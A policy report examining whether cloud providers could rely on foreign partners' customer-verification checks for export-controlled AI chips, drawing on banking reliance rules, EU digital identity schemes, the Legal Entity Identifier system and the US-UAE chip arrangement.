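Finally, the Madrid bank keeps "ultimate responsibility" for the customer checks. The recommendation does not explain why, but the rule makes sense because the Madrid bank chose to trust the Tokyo bank and earns money from the new account. Its supervisor can also punish it, but has no power over a bank in Tokyo. If the third party became liable instead, banks would have an incentive to look for the most lenient one.

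### What stays with the bank

The FATF's standard for customer checks also includes ongoing monitoring, but Recommendation 17 does not let a bank rely on a third party for this step. In draft guidelines published in June, the EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority describes monitoring as keeping customer information up to date and watching transactions over time for anything unusual (AMLA, 2026).

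The Tokyo bank could not do this for the Madrid bank. It doesn't see the payments that pass through Madrid or know what the company told the Madrid bank about its plans. It might also close the company's Tokyo account, and would then have no reason to follow the company.

The EU's Regulation 2024/1624 leaves even more of the check to the relying bank. It lists nine measures that make up a customer check and lets the bank rely on others for the same three as the FATF. The bank must do the rest itself, including screening the customer and its owners against sanctions lists. This division is almost the same as the one between an identity finding and an eligibility decision.

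### Contractors and sister companies

In reliance, the third party usually has its own relationship with the customer and follows its own procedures. In outsourcing, by contrast, a contractor checks customers for the bank, using the bank's procedures and under its control. The Madrid bank would be outsourcing if it paid a Tokyo firm to collect and check the company's papers according to the bank's instructions.

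The contractor doesn't need to be a supervised financial company, because EU law treats it as part of the bank. The bank must notify its supervisor before the work starts, check the contractor regularly and remain fully liable. It can't outsource the decision to accept a customer or the customer's risk rating. A contractor could run the software that monitors transactions, but the bank must approve the criteria for what counts as suspicious.

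Outsourcing might suit compute providers where reliance is unavailable. A US provider could hire the Japanese provider to check customers by American procedures, even if Japan had no law on customer verification. The saving would depend on how much of its existing work the Japanese provider could reuse.

Banks can rely on each other's customer checks more easily if they belong to the same group. If the group applies common rules and an authority supervises them at group level, regulators may accept the group's program as proof that documents will be available and supervision is adequate. They may also allow reliance on a sister company in a riskier country if the group's policies reduce the risk enough. A large cloud company with subsidiaries in Japan and the United States could benefit from similar terms, but an independent Japanese provider could not.

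Banks do not assume they may rely on another company's customer checks, even within the same group. ABBL (2026), the Luxembourg bankers' association, asked that new EU standards on group policies expressly permit this. It warned that companies in the same group would otherwise have to duplicate each other's work without a corresponding reduction in risk.

### Europe's broad rule and America's narrow one

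The EU regulation will apply to banks from July 10, 2027. The American rule is already in force as 31 CFR 1020.220(a)(6), part of eCFR's *Customer identification program requirements for banks*.

| | FATF standard | EU regulation | US bank rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Checks covered** | Identity, beneficial owners and purpose | Identity, beneficial owners and purpose | Any procedure in the bank's customer identification program |
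| **Acceptable third parties** | Supervised financial institutions and certain professions | Companies under EU anti-money-laundering law, or foreign ones with equivalent duties and supervision | Financial institutions under US anti-money-laundering rules and a federal regulator |
| **Access to evidence** | On request, without delay | On request, within five working days | No deadline in the rule |
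| **Agreement** | No written agreement specified | Written agreement, or an internal procedure within a group | Contract with yearly certification |
| **Liability** | Relying bank | Relying company | Not stated in the rule |

Under the EU regulation, the Madrid bank could rely on the Tokyo bank if Japan's rules and supervision were good enough. It could not rely on a bank in a country the EU has identified as high-risk, unless that bank was its own branch or subsidiary and the group met strict conditions. AMLA must issue guidelines on reliance by the day the regulation starts to apply, so companies may have little time to adapt their agreements.

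An American bank could not rely on a Tokyo bank's customer checks, because no US federal regulator supervises the Tokyo bank. Its New York branch would probably qualify. The customer must have, or be opening, an account or similar relationship with the other institution, and the reliance must be reasonable under the circumstances. The other institution must also certify every year that it has implemented its anti-money-laundering program and will carry out the specified parts of the relying bank's own identification program. Reliance under the American rules is therefore somewhat like outsourcing.

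The rule does not cover liability for mistakes, but when American regulators adopted it in 2003, they explained that a bank would not be liable for the other institution's failure if its reliance was reasonable and it had the required contract and certificates. This gives American banks more protection than European banks when they rely on another institution, though they can rely on fewer institutions.

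This precedent is discouraging for the Japanese cloud provider, because Japan has supervised its banks' customer checks for decades, yet American law doesn't let a US bank rely on them. If a US agency copied the bank rule for compute, it would exclude every provider without an American regulator, so the agreement with Japan would have no effect.

On November 17, 2026, the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) proposed to make permanent an exemption that spares banks from collecting details of a company's beneficial owners each time it opens another account, according to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026). The law firm sees little value in collecting them repeatedly. FinCEN would also confirm that banks can ask about immigration status where other risks justify it, and would stop them from accepting a taxpayer identification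 number in place of a Social Security number for an owner.

The proposal, open for comment until January 19, 2027, does not widen the group of institutions on which a bank may rely. But under it, a check can remain useful for a later account at the same bank. The date of an ownership finding would also matter more to anyone else who relies on it, because the bank might have collected the details for a much earlier account.

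### The EU's list of equivalent countries

The EU's Third Money Laundering Directive of 2005 let banks rely on customer checks by third parties in countries with equivalent rules. It also allowed simpler checks on clients that were themselves financial institutions in such countries. Mondaq's *Getting out of Europe* notes that the directive did not define equivalence. Member states instead agreed on a list of countries through a committee, and the British Treasury published it on May 12, 2008, according to Money Laundering Bulletin's *Dynamic uncertainty*.

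Spain's version, in Sepblac's *Resolution of 10 August 2012* (2012), names 12 jurisdictions. They include the three known countries in the cloud example (Japan, Singapore and the United States) and others as varied as Switzerland, Brazil and India. A Spanish bank could start by assuming that Japanese, Singaporean and American rules on customer checks were as good as Spain's.

But the Romanian anti-money-laundering office, ONPCSB, explained that listing a country created only a presumption in favor of simpler checks and did not replace risk assessment. Banks still had to apply stricter checks wherever the risk was higher. British firms built their own models of country risk and did not treat the list as definitive. The list therefore spared governments from each answering the same question, but it saved banks much less work.

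Countries left off the list had reason to complain, since their omission could affect their companies' access to European clients. Mondaq reports that STEP, an association of trust and inheritance specialists, and some offshore lawyers vigorously attacked the list, while the Tax Justice Network, which campaigns against tax havens, called it appropriate. The list also came to be used outside banking, where equivalence was a condition for market access rather than the presumption it was for banks. According to EU Reporter, a foreign clearing house could get EU recognition only if its home country had equivalent anti-money-laundering systems under the criteria that the member states had agreed on.

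The FATF revised its recommendations in February 2012 and gave risk assessment a larger role. *The Reform of the Fight against Money Laundering in the EU* describes the change as a major overhaul that led the European Commission to propose a new directive a year later. According to the European Parliament's *Prevention of the use of the financial system*, the Commission wanted to remove the provisions on equivalent countries because exemptions based on "purely geographical factors" had become less relevant. In its explanatory memorandum, available on EU Monitor, the Commission said it wanted governments, supervisors and companies to assess risks themselves and respond in proportion.

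After the new directive became law in 2015, a list of high-risk countries replaced the list of trusted ones. According to the European Commission's *What the EU is doing and why*, the EU published its first high-risk list in July 2016, based on the FATF's lists, and in 2018 adopted a method for adding countries after its own assessments.

The 2024 regulation still requires a foreign third party to follow rules equivalent to the EU's, but the bank relying on that party must now judge whether it does, with the help of official guidance. Assessing each case makes sense for managing risk, because a country with a good regulatory system can still have a careless bank. It is also expensive, because hundreds of banks may study the same country.

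A list of countries with acceptable cloud checks would have the same weakness as the old EU list. Providers in one country may use very different procedures, and a customer in a respectable country can have owners anywhere. Compute has relatively few large providers, so a state could instead list individual foreign companies whose checks it trusts. That would be harder in banking, which has thousands of institutions.

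### Why banks still repeat the work

There seem to be no public figures on how often banks rely on one another's customer checks. Practitioners generally consider it uncommon between unrelated companies. A bank that will be punished for another's mistake has good reason to do the check itself, and the other bank gains little from helping a competitor.

Some banks have tried to share customer checks through a central service, often called a KYC utility. Six large Nordic banks founded Invidem in 2019 to collect and check information about corporate customers, so that a company could supply its details once and several banks could use them. The banks decided to close it a few years later, apparently because it was more complicated to build than expected and did not look commercially viable.

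Singapore's central bank and a group of commercial banks planned a similar utility but shelved it in 2018 after concluding that it would cost too much for what it would save. Singapore was a favorable place to try one, with one financial regulator, a modern company register and a few dominant banks.

A utility saves money only if its users want the same information. If one bank asks about owners with stakes above 25 percent and another about those with stakes above 10 percent, the utility must either collect all the information for every bank or run several checks. Each bank also remains liable, so its compliance staff may examine the file again. Providers in different countries would have even more differences to reconcile than the Nordic banks.

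### Applying the bank conditions to cloud companies

Egan and Heim based their proposal for compute providers on bank KYC. Banks need licenses, and supervisors inspect their customer checks, but the proposal would first have to create such a system for compute providers. Cloud companies can usually operate without a license, and Japan has no supervisor to inspect its providers' checks. The Japanese provider in the example would therefore fail the supervision condition even if its customer checks were excellent.

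One way around this would be to rely on the customer's bank. The Singapore company presumably has a bank account, and its bank must identify the company's beneficial owners under the supervision of Singapore's central bank. A US cloud provider could ask the bank for those findings with the customer's consent. But the bank would have little reason to take on the trouble and legal risk of sharing them, and its records might not include the information the US provider needs.

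The EU regulation, for example, defines a beneficial owner as a person who holds at least 25 percent of a company or controls it by other means. If a bank can find no such person, it records this and identifies the company's senior managers instead. Suppose a listed Chinese company with thousands of small shareholders owns the Singapore customer. The bank must try to understand the ownership structure, so it should find the parent. But the personal details it must collect could all belong to managers in Singapore, and a short summary of the file could omit the parent's Chinese headquarters, which the US rule depends on.

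Resellers create a different problem. If the customer had rented through a reseller in Osaka, the Japanese provider might have checked only the reseller, and a US provider relying on that check would not know who the customer was. Even if the reseller had identified the customer, the Japanese provider would be passing on the reseller's finding. Under Recommendation 17, the third party is expected to apply its own procedures. Compute would need the same limit, because each additional company in the chain makes it harder to find out who examined the evidence.

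Speed also matters more in the cloud, where a customer can open an account online and start using machines within minutes. The relying provider would need the identity information almost at once, which is feasible if the two companies exchange it in a standard electronic form. The EU's limit of five working days for producing evidence would be too slow for a large order. If the US provider asked for documents on a Monday and received them the following Monday, 1,000 chips running continuously would already have run for 168,000 chip-hours (1,000 × 24 × 7).

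The American rule requires a bank to collect basic details before it opens an account but lets it verify them within a reasonable time afterward. The EU regulation lets a bank open the account before the identity and ownership checks are complete only if the customer can't make transactions until they are. The EU approach suits large compute orders better. The provider could let the customer set up an account and prepare its software, but withhold access to the chips until the checks are complete.

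One provider's record of a customer's purpose is also of little use to another provider. The Singapore company may have truthfully told the Japanese provider that it wanted chips for weather forecasting, but have different plans for the American chips. Even if it gives the US provider the same answer, it could start training a language model a month later. The US provider has to ask the company about its purpose directly and monitor whether the use fits the answer, as far as it can without seeing the customer's code and data.

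Ownership can change too. EU law gives companies up to 28 days to report a change of beneficial owner to the central register, so a provider that consults the register may see former owners even when companies report on time. The Japanese provider might learn of a sale first, but it would have no reason to notify the US provider unless the agreement required it to.

### How liability changes the decision

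In the earlier cost example, recognition between the two careful states was worthwhile if each additional evader did less than about $6.7 million of harm. The same threshold applies to a provider in the stricter state that relies on the other state's checks, but the provider counts only its own penalties and other losses.

Customers who want large clusters of chips may be more likely to be evaders, since export controls restrict those chips. If one such customer in 100 is an evader, the break-even figure falls to about $670,000. Saving $200 would hardly justify the risk on an order for 1,000 H200s. A provider might still rely on the foreign check to start the rental sooner, which could be worth much more than the cost of a check.

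A relying provider that bears the full penalty for a faulty foreign check will probably use reliance mainly for small, ordinary customers, while one that bears none has no reason to care whether the check was any good. The American bank rule avoids the worst of these problems by protecting a bank only if its reliance was reasonable and US authorities supervise the institution it relied on. An accepting state that can't supervise the foreign provider would need to leave more of the liability with its own provider.

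### A model reliance rule

A rule for compute could adapt the bank conditions as follows. The time limits are suggestions.

1. **Scope.** A compute provider may rely on another company's findings about a customer's legal identity, beneficial owners and ultimate parent. It must itself screen the names, establish the purpose of the rental, decide whether the customer is eligible and monitor use.
2. **Acceptable sources.** The other company must have its own relationship with the customer and must have made the check itself. A public authority must supervise its customer checks, or an accredited certifier must have approved its procedure against the accepting state's standard.
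3. **Information before service.** Before it releases any chips, the relying provider must obtain the findings themselves, with the date of the check, the evidence used and anything that the other company could not confirm.
4. **Evidence.** A written agreement must guarantee copies of the evidence within five working days. For orders above a size that the accepting state sets, the relying provider must receive and review the ownership evidence before it releases the chips.
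5. **Changes.** The other company must report any change of ownership, or any serious doubt about its findings, within two working days of learning of it. No provider may rely on findings more than 12 months old.
6. **Resellers.** A provider may rely on a reseller's check of its direct customers if the reseller meets all these conditions. It may not rely on findings that the reseller took from someone else.
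7. **Country risk.** The accepting state may exclude companies in particular countries or limit the size of orders for which providers may rely on them.
8. **Liability.** The relying provider remains liable for serving an ineligible customer. The penalty is lower if it met every condition and had no reason to doubt the findings.

The second condition departs furthest from Recommendation 17, because it accepts certification where no public supervisor exists. Without that alternative, the rule would exclude providers in Japan and most other likely partner countries. A certifier is a weaker safeguard than a bank supervisor, because it can't fine the companies it examines and those companies usually pay it. The stricter evidence requirement for large orders partly makes up for this.

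Country risk for compute would need to be assessed separately from money-laundering risk. Singapore was on the EU's list of countries with equivalent anti-money-laundering rules, yet the United States requires licenses for advanced chips going there because it sees a higher risk of diversion. A country that is good at preventing money laundering can still be a convenient place from which to rent chips on behalf of a Chinese parent company.

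In the example, the Japanese provider would first need certification. It could then send its findings about the Singapore company to the US provider electronically. Because the order is for 1,000 H200s, the US provider would also review the documents that trace the company's ultimate parent. It wouldn't have to search for those documents, but it would still need to understand them. It would also screen the names against American lists, ask what the chips were for and decide whether it needed an export license. A customer that wanted eight chips could start once the findings arrived and the US provider had done its own screening.

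### Problems that the rule would not solve

The Japanese provider would have little reason to take part, because it would be spending money and accepting duties to help a competitor win its customer. The US provider could pay for each file, or the two could agree to help each other, but a small provider with few customers would have little to offer in exchange. Cooperation between competitors also raises legal questions. Egan and Heim recommended that the US government publish guidance on how providers could share information without breaking antitrust law.

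The rule would also miss a customer who splits its work among providers, since a shared identity file does not show how many chips the customer rents from each. To find the total, providers would have to report usage to a common body or to each other, a much larger step than sharing an identity check.

Reliance would also let one provider's mistake spread to others. If ten providers check a company separately, one of them may notice that its director is a stand-in for someone else. If nine of them rely on the tenth, the company has to deceive only one provider, and it can choose which. The reporting duty would help correct the other nine files once somebody found the error, but those nine providers would have stopped looking for it.

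## Can digital identities be accepted across borders?

A provider that relies on another provider's customer file needs that provider's help, and a Japanese provider has little reason to help an American competitor. A digital identity avoids this problem because the customer holds it and can present it to any provider. EU members already have to accept some of each other's digital identities, and a global system exists for companies. These systems are good at proving that a company exists and that a certain person may act for it, but they provide much less information about who owns it.

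### How Spain comes to accept an Estonian identity card

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 910/2014* (2014), known as eIDAS, requires public services in one member state to accept electronic identities from another. For example, an Estonian consultant should be able to log in to a Spanish government website with her Estonian identity card.

Estonia first needs a qualifying identity scheme. The government can issue the identities itself, commission another body to do so, or recognize a private scheme, but at least one Estonian public service must accept them. Estonia must also ensure that the identity data belong to one particular person, and it must run an online service that lets foreign bodies confirm the data. Foreign public services can use it for free, but Estonia may set terms for companies.

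Estonia sends a description of the scheme to the other member states at least six months before formally notifying the European Commission. The other states review the scheme and can criticize it, but they cannot veto it under eIDAS. Since a 2024 amendment, certifiers must examine the scheme's cybersecurity, and the other states no longer review the parts that a certifier has approved. A certificate lasts up to five years, with a check for vulnerabilities every two years. Once Estonia has notified the Commission, the Commission publishes the scheme in an official list.

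Spain's public services have 12 months from publication to start accepting the Estonian card. Estonia must state whether the scheme offers a low, substantial or high level of assurance. A Spanish public website must accept the card if the site requires a substantial or high level from its own users and the card's level is at least as high. Accepting identities at the low level is optional. Private companies have no such duty, so a Spanish cloud provider could refuse the card.

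Under eIDAS, Estonia is liable for damage if it negligently links the identity data to the wrong person, and the card's issuer is liable if it negligently gives the card to the wrong person. Between banks, by contrast, the relying bank is usually liable for a mistake. The eIDAS rules suit a company that loses money to an impostor, but they would do less for a government whose export controls had failed, because the government would find it very hard to put a figure on its loss.

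### What the three levels require

The regulation defines the levels only by how much confidence they provide. The detailed tests are in a 2015 Commission implementing regulation, which covers companies as well as people. The table gives the main requirements.

| | Low | Substantial | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person's identity** | The issuer may assume that the person's evidence is genuine | The issuer checks the evidence and guards against lost or stolen documents | The issuer normally also compares the person's face or another physical feature with an official record |
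| **Company's identity** | Evidence that appears valid | Checked evidence of the name, legal form and any registration number | Evidence that includes a unique national identifier and is valid according to an official source |
| **Person's link to the company** | A nationally recognized procedure | An official source records the link, and the issuer checks it there | The issuer also uses unique identifiers for the company and the person |
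| **Login** | One factor, such as a password | Two different kinds of factor, such as a card and a PIN | Strong protection against copying and skilled attackers |

With common assurance levels, an accepting state could require a substantial level from a cloud customer renting eight chips and a high level from one renting 1,000, without studying each foreign scheme from scratch.

However, no level requires the issuer to find out who owns a company. A company's identity only has to include its legal name and a unique identifier. A shell company with a Chinese parent could therefore have an identity at the high level that contains only true information.

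### Few people used it

When the Commission evaluated eIDAS in 2021, 14 member states had notified 19 schemes, which covered about 59 percent of EU residents. Only 14 percent of the providers of key public services let people log in with a foreign identity. If the two figures were unrelated, a randomly chosen resident could have used a randomly chosen service in about 8 percent of cases (0.59 × 0.14 = 0.083). The Commission found that the number of successful cross-border logins was growing but very small.

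More states have notified schemes since then, but the early figures show that a duty to accept them can achieve little on its own. Notification was voluntary for states, and companies did not have to accept any scheme. Services also had to work out whether a foreign user was already in their records. The 2024 amendment made member states responsible for this matching when they provide cross-border services.

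Only an EU member state can notify a scheme, so Singapore could not put its national digital identity on the list, however reliable it was. Britain removed the chapter on electronic identification from its own version of *Regulation (EU) No 910/2014* on December 31, 2020, when its transition out of the EU ended.

### The identity wallet is late

The EU now wants to increase use through the EU Digital Identity Wallet, a phone app for keeping an official identity and other documents. By the end of 2026, each member state must offer at least one wallet that meets the high level. *Digital wallet, or the European Union Digital Identity application (EUDI Wallet)*, from Estonia's information system authority (RIA), explains that states had 24 months from December 24, 2024, when the first technical rules came into force.

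Most states will miss the deadline. Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported in September that only three of the 27 member states had delivered a wallet. A senior Latvian official expects the launch in the first half of 2027 and says that practically no country will be on time, according to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026). The two accounts may define a finished wallet differently, since the Commission is still working on the certification requirements. The EU's cybersecurity agency, quoted in Biometric Update's *EU Commission doubtful all member states will be able launch EUDI wallets*, said that no wallet had been deployed or certified in early 2026 and that it expected no security standard by the end of the year.

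The wallet could eventually matter to cloud companies. By about the end of 2027, European Union law will require companies in certain sectors, including digital infrastructure, to accept the wallet if a user asks to use it and a law or contract obliges the company to use strong authentication. Small companies are exempt.

Two of the wallet's privacy rules could hinder customer verification. First, a company that wants to accept wallets must register in the member state where it is established and declare which data it will request. An American provider with no European establishment has no obvious place to register. Second, a company can't refuse a pseudonym unless EU or national law requires it to identify the user. The EU doesn't generally require cloud providers to identify their customers, so a provider that wants real names might have to accept pseudonyms. A legal duty to verify customers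 would also let European providers insist on a real name.

### A wallet for companies

Current law requires states to offer the identity wallet to companies as well as people, but it is unclear how a company's wallet would work. The Commission therefore proposed a separate European Business Wallet in November 2025. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a compromise text from May, would limit this duty to people and leave companies to use the business wallet. One delegation objected, in comments published as the Council of the European Union's *European Business Wallets* (2026), that eIDAS already covered companies and that a parallel system risked legal uncertainty.

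The Business Wallet would have to contain at least the company's official name and a unique identifier, based on official registers. It could also hold other signed facts, such as a tax number or an address. The owner would have to report changes to its name, identifier, country or digital address within two working days, and the wallet's provider would have to verify those details at least every 72 hours. That is far more often than banks or cloud providers are likely to look up a customer, but the checks could miss a change of parent company, because a company can get a new parent without changing any of those details.

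Anyone relying on the wallet would also need to check whether the person using it has the authority to act for the company. A legal representative, or someone else legally authorized to do so, must set up the wallet. The company can then let employees use it, but these permissions are technical and do not create a power of attorney. An employee might be able to send an order for 1,000 chips from the wallet without having the legal power to sign the contract.

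The proposal is more open to the rest of the world than eIDAS is to foreign identity schemes. It offers two routes:

- **A European wallet for a foreign company.** An EU provider could issue one to the Singapore-registered company after an approved identity check. The company could have only one set of identity data, and national supervisors would cooperate to prevent duplicates.
- **Recognition of a foreign wallet.** The Commission could declare a foreign wallet, or a country's whole framework for wallets, equivalent to the European one. It would first assess data protection, cybersecurity and independence from "high-risk governments", and it could suspend or repeal the decision later.

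The second route is an equivalence decision like those in finance, so even a good foreign system would have no right to acceptance. Political considerations could also influence the test of independence from certain governments. The proposal does not require the foreign country to accept European wallets in return.

Lawmakers in the European Parliament gave the plan a first approval in September 2026, according to MLex's *European Business Wallets plan gets first Parliament approval* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU pushes for digital wallets to streamline cross-border business verification* reports that EU leaders want a final agreement before the end of the year. Under the Council text, the Commission would have a year to write most of the technical rules, and public bodies would have to accept the wallets two years after the last of those rules applied. If the law took effect early in 2027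 and the Commission met its deadlines, public bodies would have to accept the wallets from around early 2030, but cloud companies still would not.

### Equal reliability, wherever the identity comes from

States outside the EU could use a model law that the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted in July 2022. It covers identity management and trust services, such as electronic signatures. Countries can copy the text into their own legislation, but few appear to have done so.

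The law's main test for foreign identities is whether the method used abroad is as reliable as the accepting state requires at home. If so, the result has the same legal effect as a domestic identification. The foreign method need not use the same technology or procedure, and international standards help determine whether it is reliable enough. A country that had enacted the law could not reject a Singaporean identity merely because it came from Singapore.

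A state can name an authority to judge foreign digital identity systems in advance, which would give cloud providers a clear answer. Without such a decision, a provider would have to judge the foreign system itself and might learn only in court that it was wrong. Providers facing penalties under export law would probably repeat the identity check.

The model law also leaves in place any legal requirement to identify someone by a particular procedure. If a country's cloud rules required providers to inspect certain documents, a foreign digital identity would not replace that step, even if it were equally reliable. The US rule of November 2026 prescribes no documents, so a provider could presumably use a digital identity for part of its due diligence, though not for the part about ownership.

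### A global number for companies

The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) comes closer to what the US rule requires, because its records can identify a company's parent. It is a 20-character code that identifies companies and other organizations worldwide. Financial regulators promoted it after the 2008 financial crisis, when they struggled to work out which companies in a banking group owed money to whom. Roughly three million organizations have one, many because financial rules require it for trading.

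The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), a Swiss non-profit overseen by a committee of public authorities, runs the system and accredits the organizations that issue the codes. A company applies to one of these issuers, which checks the company's name, address, legal form and registration number against a source such as the national company register. The public record shows whether the issuer fully confirmed these details, partly confirmed them or relied only on what the company told it.

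The company is supposed to report changes when they happen, and the issuer rechecks the record at each yearly renewal. If the company doesn't renew, the record stays online but its status changes to "lapsed". A provider that looked only for a matching number could rely on details that nobody had checked for years.

Each company must also report its direct and ultimate parents, but the ownership data are much less complete than the basic details. Most records give a reason for not naming a parent. The company may say that individuals own it, that its parent has no LEI, or that the information is not public. Some of these reasons are ordinary, since many companies have no corporate parent, but a company that wants to hide its parent can also use them.

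Even in a complete record, the ultimate parent is the highest company that includes the customer in its consolidated accounts. The record would therefore normally omit a minority investor from China, whom due diligence under the US rule should uncover, and anyone who controls the customer through people acting on their behalf.

### Proving who may act for the company

Anybody can copy an LEI from the public database, so the number does not show that the person quoting it works for the company. GLEIF created a digital form, the verifiable LEI (vLEI), to solve this. It is a set of signed electronic credentials that form a chain:

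1. GLEIF approves an issuer and gives it a credential.
2. The issuer checks the identities of the company's authorized representatives, including in a live session, and gives the company a credential tied to its LEI.
3. With the company's authorization, the issuer gives a credential to a person with an official role, such as a director, after confirming the role.
4. The company can also have credentials issued for other roles, such as a purchasing manager.

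When the director presents this credential, the provider's software checks each signature back to GLEIF. A forger would need to steal or misuse a signing key, which is harder than making a convincing picture of an identity card. The provider does not need to contact the issuer's government or another cloud company, so the check can take seconds.

This protects against forged documents better than against dishonest insiders. A director who lends out a credential, or who serves only as a front for someone else, would pass every check. The vLEI is also new, and few companies seem to have one.

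### What a credential would settle for the Singapore company

Suppose the Singapore-registered company presents a vLEI to the US provider and asks for 1,000 H200 chips. The provider could quickly confirm that the company exists, see its registration number and address, and establish that the person placing the order is a director. It might still have to check whether one director alone can sign a contract of that size. Apart from that, it would have little reason to ask the Japanese provider for copies of the company's registration papers.

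The **ultimate parent** would be harder to establish. If the customer's LEI record lists a parent that has its own LEI, the parent's record should show where it is headquartered, which is the fact the American test depends on. A listed parent in Shanghai would be strong evidence that the test applied. If no parent were listed, the provider would still have to trace the owners of a customer this large, because the omission would be much weaker evidence that the test did not apply.

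A credential would not reveal the user behind a reseller either. If the Singapore company rents the chips to others, its vLEI is still valid but identifies the company, not the users. The provider could require the reseller to collect credentials from its own customers, but it would depend on the reseller to pass them all on.

No register can confirm the purpose of the rental either. The director could sign a declaration of the purpose, which might still be false but would give the provider proof of a broken promise if the company used the chips for something else.

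The technology could carry better ownership information if someone collected it. EU law already allows signed electronic statements about almost any characteristic of a company. An accredited certifier could trace the Singapore company's owners and issue a dated statement naming the ultimate parent and its headquarters, which the company could then show to providers in Japan and the United States. Tracing the owners would be the expensive part, and the US government would still have to decide which certifiers to trust.

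## Where do governments already accept a partner state's vetting of companies?

Customs agencies routinely accept each other's vetting of trading companies, and the United States accepts Canada's vetting of defense companies for many exports. But the United States approves companies itself under its arrangement with the United Arab Emirates (UAE), which is the case closest to cloud computing.

### What the United States and the UAE agreed in May 2025

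In May 2025 the presidents of the two countries announced plans for a campus of AI data centers in Abu Dhabi, starting with 1 gigawatt of capacity and eventually reaching 5 gigawatts. The Emirati technology company G42 would build it, and American companies would help operate it.

The US Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) includes a one-sentence commitment on customer verification. The two countries would "work together to enhance Know-Your-Customer protocols" for access to the campus's computing power, which they reserved for the largest US cloud companies and other approved providers. The sentence does not specify which government will supervise providers or what they must ask their customers. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025) adds that the project would meet US security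 standards and that a joint working group would start within 30 days. The protocols do not appear to be public.

The UAE promised to harmonize its regulations with those of the United States, but the United States made no such promise, and neither government promised to accept the other's checks. The White House, quoted in Economy Middle East's *Sheikh Mohamed, Trump launch largest AI campus outside US*, said that the UAE would "further align their national security regulations with the United States".

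G42's experience over the following months suggests that good checks by a foreign company counted for little on their own. According to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025), the company screened its customers, did not let Chinese nationals work in its data centers, and watched for usage that might mean a customer was training a very large model. These measures had earned it export licenses under the Biden administration. In October 2025, however, after the UAE had agreed to invest in the United States, the Trump administration approved chips for the UAE only if they went to American companies such as Oracle.

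G42 announced its own chip licensing the next month. Its press release, carried by Medianet (2025), describes the company's compliance system as "approved under" Commerce Department guidelines. According to Middle East AI News' *G42 announces assurance framework project for Pax Silica*, both governments guided the system's development, and its controls follow American cybersecurity standards. UAE officials therefore had some influence on how G42 protects its chips, but the company needed American approval to get them.

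The United States has also worked this way outside the UAE. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) reports that the Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule but has since imposed many of the same KYC requirements country by country or case by case.

### A better status for the country, and a list of names

On July 10, 2026, the United States eased its export controls on the UAE. According to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security removed the UAE from two country groups that it uses to restrict exports related to missiles and to chemical and biological weapons. It moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, whose members can receive many sensitive goods without individual licenses.

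Other members of the group enjoy this status as countries. For the UAE, the bureau limited the main benefits to organizations that it names in a new list, Supplement No. 8 to part 740 of the export regulations. Anyone else in the UAE still needs a license for advanced AI chips. The list has three parts:

- **UAE government agencies**, including the armed forces but not state-owned companies or government contractors.
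- **Two Emirati AI companies**, G42 (with its cloud subsidiary) and Core42.
- **Eight American companies and their subsidiaries**: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.

The approvals of G42 and Core42 expire on April 6, 2027, 270 days after the rule took effect, unless the bureau announces otherwise. To keep their status, both companies must "become U.S. companies" by then or apply again. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes that the rule does not define this phrase. It could mean moving a headquarters, incorporating in the United States or finding American owners. Whatever the phrase means, the United States would rather bring these companies under its own jurisdiction than depend on Emirati supervision of them.

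Other companies can apply to join the list. The Secretary of Commerce decides within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The decision depends on US security and foreign policy interests, including the applicant's ability to comply with the rules and its record of complying. UAE authorities have no formal role, so the United States is approving individual companies itself rather than relying on the UAE to verify them.

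The UAE's own system played some part in the upgrade. The Bureau of Industry and Security praised the country's export controls when it explained the decision, and it approved the government's agencies as a group, though it keeps an export control officer in the UAE to monitor trade. But the bureau also cited Emirati help in a recent military operation and more than $1 trillion of investment in the United States. Its announcement, *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), adds that the UAE reaffirmed a promise to match its AI data centers with investments in American ones. In *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) nevertheless find it unclear what the United States got in return. Because there were so many reasons for the decision, another country could not tell how much it would improve its chances of a similar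 upgrade by supervising its own companies better.

The bureau expects the rule to save about 50 license applications a year, a saving it estimates at 25 hours of paperwork and $950. The approved companies presumably care much more about speed and certainty, since a data center earns nothing while it waits for a license to receive its chips.

### Approved providers must still check their customers

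Supplement No. 8 lists organizations that may receive chips, but not the customers who may rent them. Approval does not override the rules on prohibited uses and users in part 744 of the export regulations, where the bureau put its new test for data-center customers in November 2026. Microsoft can therefore bring H200s into Abu Dhabi without a license, but it would apparently need one before it rented more than 757 of them to a Chinese-owned company. To know whether it needs the license, it has to trace the customer's ultimate parent.

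Even the providers that the United States trusts most must therefore verify large customers. If the Singapore-registered company had rented chips from Microsoft in Abu Dhabi, another provider could infer from Microsoft's place on the list that American officials trusted Microsoft, but not who owned the customer.

Morgan Lewis expects the UAE rule to be the template for other partners, in the Gulf and elsewhere. Japan would gain little from a similar list for its own data centers, which can generally already receive the chips without a license. A Japanese provider that wanted to build in Singapore might gain more, since it needs a license there and its American competitors generally do not. Approving the provider by name would remove that disadvantage without any agreement between governments about customer checks.

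### Showing the customer list to Washington

In another program for approving foreign data centers, the United States pays much closer attention to their customers. A "validated end user" is a foreign company that the US government has examined in advance, so that exporters can send it controlled goods without a license for each shipment. The Federal Register's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) opened the program to data centers in countries where advanced chips require a license, except countries under a US arms embargo.

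The applicant must list its current and potential customers, unless a law or other exceptional circumstance prevents this. It must also disclose its dealings with organizations on US sanctions and export-control lists. If it is a cloud provider, it describes how it manages its customers' identities and access. It also explains how much computing power each type of use requires, which would help officials notice a customer whose order is too large for its stated purpose.

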